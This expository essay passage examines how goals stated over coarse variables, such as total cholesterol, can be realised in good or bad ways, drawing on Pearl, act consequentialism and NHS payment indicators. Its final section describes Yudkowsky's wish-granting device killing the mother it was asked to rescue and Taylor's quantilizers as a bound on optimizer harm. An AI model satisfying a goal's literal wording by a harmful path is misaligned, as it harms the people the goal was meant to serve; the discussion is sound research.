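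Pearl shows that imaging agrees with the do operation for any definite value, given two conditions. Worlds with the same past must count as equally similar, and imaging must divide the moved probability among them in proportion to the probability they already had. Unlike the do operation, imaging also gives an answer for "x₂ or x₃". That answer is correct if somebody looks at the circumstances and picks x₂ or x₃ in the same ratio as people in those circumstances already do. The insurance example in the last section filled in "a cheap plan" in the same way, by assuming that customers buy what their company usually sells.

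Pearl tests this on a complaint after a terrible dinner: "We should have asked the taxi driver to drop us at either of the other two restaurants." Drivers take 80 per cent of customers to restaurant 1, where the speaker ate, and 10 per cent each to restaurants 2 and 3. From these figures alone, imaging gives restaurants 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each.

Now suppose that one driver in ten always goes to restaurant 3. The other nine usually go to restaurant 1, sometimes to restaurant 2 and never to restaurant 3. This fits the same figures. If a customer rules out restaurant 1, the nine all go to restaurant 2, so its probability becomes .9.

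This can reverse the advice. Suppose the chance of a good meal is .5 at restaurant 1, .2 at restaurant 2 and .9 at restaurant 3. If restaurants 2 and 3 are equally likely, "either of the other two" gives a .55 chance of a good meal, slightly better than restaurant 1. With the two types of driver, the chance is .9 × .2 + .1 × .9 = .27, much worse than restaurant 1.

Pearl presents the disagreement as a conversation between a defender of imaging and a defender of causal models. The first says that anyone who knows about the two types of driver should use .9, and that .5 is the best estimate for anyone who doesn't. The second replies that the answer should be an interval, here from .2 to .9, and that a single figure requires a model of how each driver reacts when a customer removes an option. Neither is clearly right, but the second has the better case when a decision depends on the answer,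 because the .5 isn't based on any evidence about what drivers do when a customer forbids their favourite restaurant. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, have since proposed valuing "A or B" as a weighted average over the causal models that make it true, so their method also needs weights.

Other ways of valuing a coarse option use only its worst or its best realisation, so they need no probabilities. Each makes sense under some assumption about who will choose the realisation.

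| How to value "set the total to medium" | Risk of heart disease | Who or what chooses the realisation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | .8 | somebody hostile, or somebody about whom one knows nothing and can't take a chance |
| Best case | .1 | somebody who knows about HDL and LDL, can produce either result and wants to protect the heart |
| Equal probabilities | .45 | a coin toss |
| Proportions in the population | .609 | whatever already gives people their levels |
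| Range | .1 to .8 | not specified |

In the insurance example, the result of the instruction "buy me a cheap plan" depends heavily on who chooses the plan. If a well-informed friend chooses, the customer gets cover as good as the expensive plan's for less money. If a broker who earns a bigger commission on the bad cheap plan chooses, nine out of ten of her claims will fail.

Judging a goal only by its worst or best realisation gives useless advice if we ignore who will choose the realisation. In the linear model, where the heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL, a patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a score of 210. The worst way to raise her total by 1 adds 152 to her score, so somebody who always assumed the worst would reject nearly every goal of this kind. The best way is to replace all her LDL with HDL, which lowers her score to −181. But the best way to lower her total by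 1 gives a score of −179. Somebody who always assumed the best would hardly care whether she raised or lowered her total, because a perfect chooser would help her so much either way.

### The same problem in ethics

In the 1960s, the philosophers Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda noticed a similar difficulty with act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Philosophers now call it the problem of act versions. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, illustrates it with a bag of cookies. The best thing you could do is open the bag and eat just one. But if you opened it, you would eat them all and be sick, so opening it has a worse outcome than leaving it shut. Act consequentialism then implies both that you ought to open the bag and eat one and that you ought not to open the bag, and you can't do both.

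"Open the bag", like "set the total to medium", has a good version and a bad one. The contradiction comes from valuing the coarse act by the version that would actually happen, while giving the specific act a different value.

Maximalists avoid the contradiction by directly assessing only fully specific acts. An act is fully specific if nothing else the agent could do along with it would make it more specific. A less specific act is permissible if it is part of some permissible, fully specific one. In Portmore's example, a doctor can inject a patient with the proper dose of a drug, inject an improper dose, or not inject him at all. She hates the patient, and if she injected him she would choose a dose that killed him. Maximalists say she may inject him, because giving the proper dose is permissible and involves injecting him, but they don't say she may give the improper dose.

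For maximalists, then, a general act is permissible if a specific act that involves it is permissible. Portmore finds the reverse rule, that any act involving a permissible act is itself permissible, absurd. A father may feed his daughter, but he may not feed her broken glass, although that involves feeding her. Similarly, a good realisation of X can make it reasonable to increase X without making every way of increasing X reasonable.

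*Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017) applies the rule to any property that is supposed to make acts permissible, including non-consequentialist ones such as the Kantian property of following a principle that everybody could follow. Whatever the property is, a specific act might have it while the general act it involves does not.

No one could describe an act in every detail, and Portmore lets the description stop where further detail would make no moral difference, which is the indifference condition again. Suppose you will win a million dollars if you think of a number greater than 10, and nothing else depends on which number you think of. Thinking of 11 is then specific enough, although "a number greater than 10" could always be made more precise.

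Johan Gustafsson argued in *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* that maximalism gives the wrong advice in some cases. In *Binary act consequentialism* (2024), he defends a rival view that compares each act only with not doing it. In his example, marrying Ophelia would be best for Hamlet, not marrying second best and marrying someone else worst, but if Hamlet married, he would marry someone else. Marrying is therefore worse than not marrying, while marrying Ophelia is better than not marrying her, so on the binary view Hamlet ought not to marry and ought to marry Ophelia.

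Gustafsson argues that Hamlet can still avoid doing anything wrong by marrying Ophelia. If he did marry her, marrying her would no longer have a bad outcome, so the advice against it would no longer apply. Gustafsson's main argument for the view is that "you ought to do this" seems to mean the same as "it would be wrong not to". Not doing something is rarely a fully specific act, so maximalists need one explanation of why fully specific acts are wrong and another of why less specific acts are wrong.

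Whether or not the view is right about obligation, it describes coarse goals well. "Marry" is a bad goal for Hamlet and "marry Ophelia" is a good one, although he can't achieve the second without achieving the first. But this guidance works only if he hears all of it. If he heard only "don't marry", he would follow it and get his second-best outcome.

### People who would not choose the best version

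Maximalism in effect values a coarse act by its best version, which is reasonable if the agent will choose that version. Professor Procrastinate, an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), would not choose it. An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it, because then nobody reviews the book. Nothing prevents him from writing it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off.

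Jackson and Pargetter distinguish two views of what he ought to do. Actualists value an option by what would happen if he took it, so they tell him to decline. Possibilists look at what he could do, so they tell him to accept and write. Cohen's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* traces the debate to an argument that utilitarianism was incoherent.

Actualism seems to excuse people because of their own faults, and it can recommend terrible things. Gustafsson discusses an example by Jacob Ross in which an absent-minded grandfather is about to give a small girl arsenic instead of water. Drain cleaner would injure her badly but not kill her, so it is better than what he would otherwise do. Combined with the binary view, actualism implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner. Gustafsson replies that the combination also implies that he ought to give her water, and that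 only water lets him avoid doing anything wrong. He adds that when the choices come one after another, maximalists who are actualists also imply that the grandfather ought to pour the drain cleaner, if he has to decide on that first and would otherwise reach for the arsenic.

Portmore thinks the case of Procrastinate is underdescribed. Perhaps Procrastinate would write the review if he resolved now to start as soon as the book arrived. Writing is then within his control, so he ought to accept and make the resolution. Or perhaps he would put it off whatever he resolved now. In that case "accept and write" isn't one of his present options, so he should decline. Maximalism gives the right answer in both cases, provided his options include only what he can now bring about.

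This is a good reply, though few people are at either extreme. Suppose that even a firm resolution would leave a probability q that he writes the review. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1, Jeffrey's rule values accepting at

3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is more than the 2 he gets by declining if q is above a half. The resolution matters because it raises q, and he should make it before he works out the sum.

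Timmerman describes hybridism, a view that separates a moral "ought" from a practical one. In the practical sense, which takes people's shortcomings into account, a person sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. Procrastinate could then be morally obliged to accept and write the review, and still be well advised to decline.

The editor can't decide on Procrastinate's behalf to write the review. Even if he could easily write it by deciding to, she has to choose between inviting him and inviting a less brilliant colleague who always delivers, so she needs to estimate what he will do. "Review this book" may therefore be a goal that he ought to adopt but that she ought not to give him.

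## Restating a goal so that it settles enough

The editor could also invite Procrastinate on condition that he sends the first page by Friday, and otherwise give the book to her reliable colleague. That rules out the result she fears most, in which he accepts and nobody reviews the book, while still letting him write the review however he likes.

Anyone who gives or receives a goal stated over a macro-variable can restate it in a similar way:

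1. List the outcomes that matter.
2. List the realisations that whoever pursues the goal can reach and would choose, with the means of reaching each.
3. Compare their effects on each outcome.
4. Repair the wording only where those effects differ.

Outcomes come first because a difference between two realisations matters only if it affects something that somebody cares about.

### One patient, step by step

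A hypothetical 58-year-old patient had a heart attack last year. Her total cholesterol is 5.9 mmol/L, of which 4.1 is in LDL, 1.2 in HDL and 0.6 in other particles. Her notes contain the goal "lower this patient's total cholesterol by 1 mmol/L" (about 39 mg/dL).

The outcomes that matter to her are another heart attack or a stroke, death from any cause, diabetes, and how she feels from day to day. Death is included because a treatment that protects the heart can still kill in another way. Berzuini and Bernardinelli recommend that researchers and guideline panels keep a dated record of what they have to decide, their options, and the benefits, harms and burdens that would favour each. If researchers also record the competing explanations before seeing the results, they are less able to pick whichever one fits afterwards, as the charity did with each town's results.

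The woman's total cholesterol would fall by 1 if LDL fell by 1, if HDL fell by 1, or if each fell by a half. It might also fall because she became seriously ill. Her doctor wouldn't choose illness, has no ordinary treatment that lowers only HDL, and wouldn't want one. That leaves a statin, a PCSK9 inhibitor, and a diet that replaces saturated fat with vegetable oil, all of which work mainly by lowering LDL. A doctor who had never heard of LDL and HDL couldn't draw up this list, but might still notice a problem if studies disagreed. Dong imagines scientists in the 1950s who find such disagreement in studies of total cholesterol, and thinks they could reasonably suspect that the total combines things with different effects.

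Suppose that without treatment she has a 20 per cent chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next five years and a 5 per cent chance of developing diabetes. If the statin trials apply to her, lowering her LDL by 1 mmol/L with a statin would multiply her risk of a heart attack or stroke by 0.77, to 15.4 per cent. The statin would also raise her odds of diabetes by about 12 per cent, taking that risk to about 5.6 per cent. A PCSK9 inhibitor should lower her risk of a heart attack or stroke about as much for the same fall in LDL, though its effect on diabetes is less certain. The trials of vegetable oils don't support expecting as much benefit from the diet.

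The two drugs are similar enough that the goal doesn't need to specify which one to use. But the original wording also allows the diet, which may be much less effective, so it should be changed.

### Five repairs

The table applies each repair separately to the original goal.

| Repair | New wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the total with the component that does the work | Lower her LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L | The number of LDL particles, the means and its side effects, how long the fall lasts |
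| Name the means | Prescribe her a statin | The dose, whether she takes it, how far her LDL falls |
| Limit the components | Lower her total cholesterol by 1 mmol/L without raising LDL or lowering HDL | Effects that bypass cholesterol, how long the fall lasts |
| Fix the realisation distribution | Lower her total cholesterol by 1 mmol/L with whatever the lipid clinic usually gives patients like her | Which treatment she gets |
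| State the outcome | Cut her five-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by a fifth, and use her LDL to check progress | The means, and every outcome the goal doesn't mention |

England's health service has changed its cholesterol targets from the total to a component. It pays general practices partly through the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which awards points for meeting indicators. *Information relating to indicators no longer in the Quality and Outcomes Framework* lists a retired indicator, the share of patients with coronary heart disease whose last measured cholesterol was 5 mmol/L or less. The newer indicator, in *Cardiovascular disease prevention* by NICE, which advises the health service on treatment, requires an LDL of 2.0 or less, or a non-HDL cholesterol (the total minus HDL) of 2.6 or less. If the woman lost 0.7 of LDL and 0.3 of HDL, her total would fall to 4.9, which meets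 the old standard. Her non-HDL cholesterol would fall only from 4.7 to 4.0, because losing HDL doesn't affect it.

Restating the goal this way requires finding out which component causes the effect and then measuring it. People may pick the wrong component, as the researchers who hoped to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL seem to have done. The component may also be a total itself. LDL cholesterol can fall by more than the number of particles does, so a doctor who thinks the particles cause the damage would have to restate the goal again in terms of apoB.

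Naming the means in the goal deals with both differing realisations and side effects, if a good trial has tested that means on the outcomes that matter. The trials of flecainide and torcetrapib counted deaths however the drugs caused them. But naming one means excludes better ones, and some patients can't use it. The payment table in *CVD prevention indicators* (2025) bases payments to practices on the share of patients on a statin, and has to allow another lipid-lowering treatment for patients who decline statins or for whom they are unsuitable.

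The named means may also fail to bring about the intended change. The patient may not take the tablets, or the drug may act as designed without achieving its purpose. Berzuini and Bernardinelli cite tipifarnib, which blocks an enzyme that normally modifies KRAS, a protein that drives some cancers. Blocking the enzyme didn't necessarily stop KRAS from working, because a different modification could keep it active.

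Limits on components are useful when one part does harm and another protects. In the simple model with only LDL and HDL, where the heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL, lowering HDL by 2 and raising LDL by 1 lowers the total by 1 but raises the score by 4. If LDL may not rise, the score can still go up, but by at most 1, which happens when the whole fall in the total comes from HDL. If HDL may not fall either, LDL has to fall by at least 1, so the score drops by at least 2. These limits still allow LDL to fall by 2 while HDL rises by 1, which lowers the score by 5. A rule that permitted only congruent changes, in which a single part moves, would exclude that result.

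Anyone who sets such limits has to measure every part and know the direction of its effect. A strict limit can exclude a good treatment for a trivial reason. For example, it could exclude a drug that greatly lowers LDL because the drug also lowers HDL by a hundredth. Limits on the parts also don't protect against a bypass. If torcetrapib changed this woman's cholesterol by the same percentages as in its trial, her LDL would fall by 1.02 mmol/L and her HDL would rise by 0.87 mmol/L. The drug would satisfy the goal "lower her LDL by 1 mmol/L without lowering her HDL", although patients on torcetrapib died at a higher rate.

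Fixing the realisation distribution means asking for the usual mixture of treatments. Suppose the lipid clinic's records show that, of every 100 patients like her, 80 take a statin alone, 15 take a statin with a second tablet, and 5 have injections. The clinic can then predict her average result from those patients without knowing which part of cholesterol matters. The prediction fails if the mixture changes, as it did when the gym closed, or if she differs from earlier patients in an important way. This repair also keeps the clinic's usual mistakes, because she would get the usual treatment even when there is a better one.

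A goal stated as an outcome comes closest to what the woman wants, but nobody can observe whether it has been met. She will either have a heart attack or not, and neither result shows whether her risk fell from 20 to 16 per cent. The effect would be hard to detect even across a whole practice. According to NICE, an average practice with 10,000 patients has about 480 with cardiovascular disease. If 4 per cent of them had a heart attack or stroke each year, that would be about 19 people, and lowering everyone's LDL by 1 mmol/L would reduce the number to about 15. Such a count commonly varies by four in either direction by chance.

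This is why it makes sense to measure LDL as a sign of progress. But a sign is reliable only while people change it in the usual ways. For example, a thermometer shows whether a child has a fever, unless the child has been holding it against a lamp.

The stated outcome can also be incomplete or wrong. "A heart attack or stroke" is itself a total, which could fall while strokes became more common. Berzuini and Bernardinelli describe how the aim of treatment changed for patients with stomach ulcers who were infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Doctors had aimed to heal the ulcers, but evidence about the infection led them to try to clear it and stop the ulcers from coming back as well.

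This patient's goal doesn't need all five repairs. If the goal is to lower LDL, a fall in HDL doesn't count towards it, and a condition on the means excludes the vegetable oil. The comparison of genes and drugs also suggested that duration matters. The goal could therefore be "lower her LDL cholesterol by at least 1 mmol/L, with a drug that has prevented heart attacks in trials, and keep it down". Her doctor can still choose between a statin and a PCSK9 inhibitor.

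### When to stop

The new goal doesn't specify which statin she should take, at what dose or at what time of day. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, argue that this kind of specification never ends, because researchers would always have to answer another causal question before they could ask a well-defined one. Hernán and Taubman preferred questions about exercise to questions about obesity, but an hour of strenuous exercise could be running, cycling, rugby or boxing, which may have very different effects on mortality. Researchers would have to know whether sprinting has the same effect as middle-distance running to judge whether "running" is specific enough, and then compare 100 metres with 200 to judge whether "sprinting" is.

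This is a good objection to demanding a description with no variation left in it, but somebody making a decision usually has only a few options and needs just enough detail to choose between them. Berzuini and Bernardinelli use the word "closure" for the question of whether uncertainty about other causal pathways could change the proposed decision. That question can be answered without knowing every pathway. Applied to goals, this means that specification can stop once the remaining differences between realisations could not change the decision. Hernán advises specifying until no meaningful vagueness remains, and under this rule vagueness is meaningful when removing it could change the decision.

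A statin lowers the woman's risk of a heart attack or stroke by 4.6 percentage points and raises her risk of diabetes by about 0.6. If the odds of diabetes rise by 18 per cent, the top of the trials' confidence interval, her risk of diabetes goes up by about 0.85 points. Even then, she would have to consider diabetes more than five times as bad as a heart attack or stroke to refuse the statin for that reason. She can therefore start taking it before anyone knows whether the diabetes comes from low LDL, extra receptors or weight gain.

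The same uncertainty could change a company's decision about a drug that lowers LDL without adding receptors, because such a drug would still raise the risk of diabetes if low LDL itself is the cause.

Berzuini and Bernardinelli warn that a failure to detect harm is reassuring only if the studies would probably have detected a harm large enough to affect the decision. In the large trial of the PCSK9 inhibitor evolocumab, the hazard ratio for new diabetes was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.17. The trial neither established that the drug causes diabetes nor ruled out a risk like the statins', so it gives the woman little reason to choose injections over tablets in order to avoid diabetes.

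Vandenbroucke and colleagues give an example where a goal needs little detail about the treatment. High blood pressure can arise in the kidneys, the heart or the blood vessels, and doctors treat it with several kinds of drug that work in different ways. Patients generally benefit from lower blood pressure whatever the cause and whichever drug they take, so specifying the drug precisely would be a waste of time. The English payment scheme rewards practices for getting patients under 80 with high blood pressure to 140/90 or below, and older ones to 150/90 or below, without naming any drug.

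Sometimes it is reasonable to stop refining a goal even though a remaining difference could change the decision, because finding out would take more effort than a better decision is worth. Limiting where a goal applies can also be easier than describing it more finely. Dong's example is biodiversity, which tends to go with stable ecosystems. Two equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact, and so in how stable they are. Dong thinks that biodiversity can still count as a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems where species interact in roughly similar ways. A conservation body could therefore keep the goal "increase biodiversity" for a group of similar ponds without working out every species interaction.

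A judgement that nothing else matters can cover only the possibilities people have thought of. Berzuini and Bernardinelli expect such judgements to need revision, and they want people to state what new evidence prompted each revision. The woman's doctor can similarly arrange a blood test and an appointment in three months to check whether her LDL has fallen and whether she has new symptoms.

### Who carries out the goal

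How much the wording has to settle also depends on who will act on it. If the woman's doctor shares her aims and knows the evidence, "lower her total cholesterol by 1 mmol/L" is already good enough, because the doctor would prescribe a statin without considering any way of lowering HDL. If the doctor were less sure what the goal was for, adding "to prevent another heart attack" would achieve much of what the other repairs do.

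Suppose a clinic is paid according to its patients' cholesterol readings. Adding the purpose to its contract would not change its income. Under the old indicator, it would have earned as much for a patient whose total fell to 4.9 through a loss of HDL as for one whose LDL fell.

Aiming at LDL removes that problem but leaves others. According to *CVD prevention indicators*, practices can earn points for patients with heart disease, narrowed leg arteries or a past stroke whose latest cholesterol reading meets the LDL or non-HDL target. The maximum is 44 points in 2025/26, up from 16 the year before. If the woman's LDL falls from 4.1 to 3.1, her risk of a heart attack or stroke falls by 23 per cent, but she doesn't count towards the target. If another patient's LDL falls from 2.1 to 2.0, the same calculation gives a reduction of less than 3 per cent, yet this brings the patient within the target.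 A practice that cared only about points would therefore treat the second patient first. It would stop once half of its patients had reached the target, because the upper threshold is 50 per cent.

These incentives don't show that practices behave this way. Most doctors want their patients to live, whatever the scheme pays for. The scheme also offers up to 38 points for prescribing statins or suitable alternatives, so a practice gains from treating the woman even if her LDL never reaches 2.0. A practice that prescribed tablets nobody took would earn these points but not the ones for the readings.

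NICE says that practices should be able to make exceptions for patients who decline treatment or already take as much as they can tolerate. Without exceptions, a practice could lose money by looking after patients it can't bring to the target. But somebody has to decide which patients qualify, and a practice that wanted only the points would have a reason to make too many exceptions.

### Wishes and ordinary practice

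Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a chooser that shares none of our aims, a device that resets time unless a stated outcome occurs. Somebody in a wheelchair uses it to try to get their mother out of a burning building. They ask for her to be far from the building's centre, the farther the better. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, because nobody can foresee which of their values a particular path will violate. In 2024 he added that the example is about the complexity of human values, not about AI.

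The device can choose any path that physics allows, whereas a doctor usually chooses among ordinary treatments. Jessica Taylor proposed software agents called "quantilizers", which also start from ordinary practice. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explains them. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions, such as how likely people are to perform each one, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary practice. If one doctor in 100,000 would lower a reading by a fatal method, the quantilizer would choose that method at most one time in 10,000. Picking from the top hundredth raises the limit to a hundred times the ordinary harm.

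The result depends heavily on the distribution. Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.
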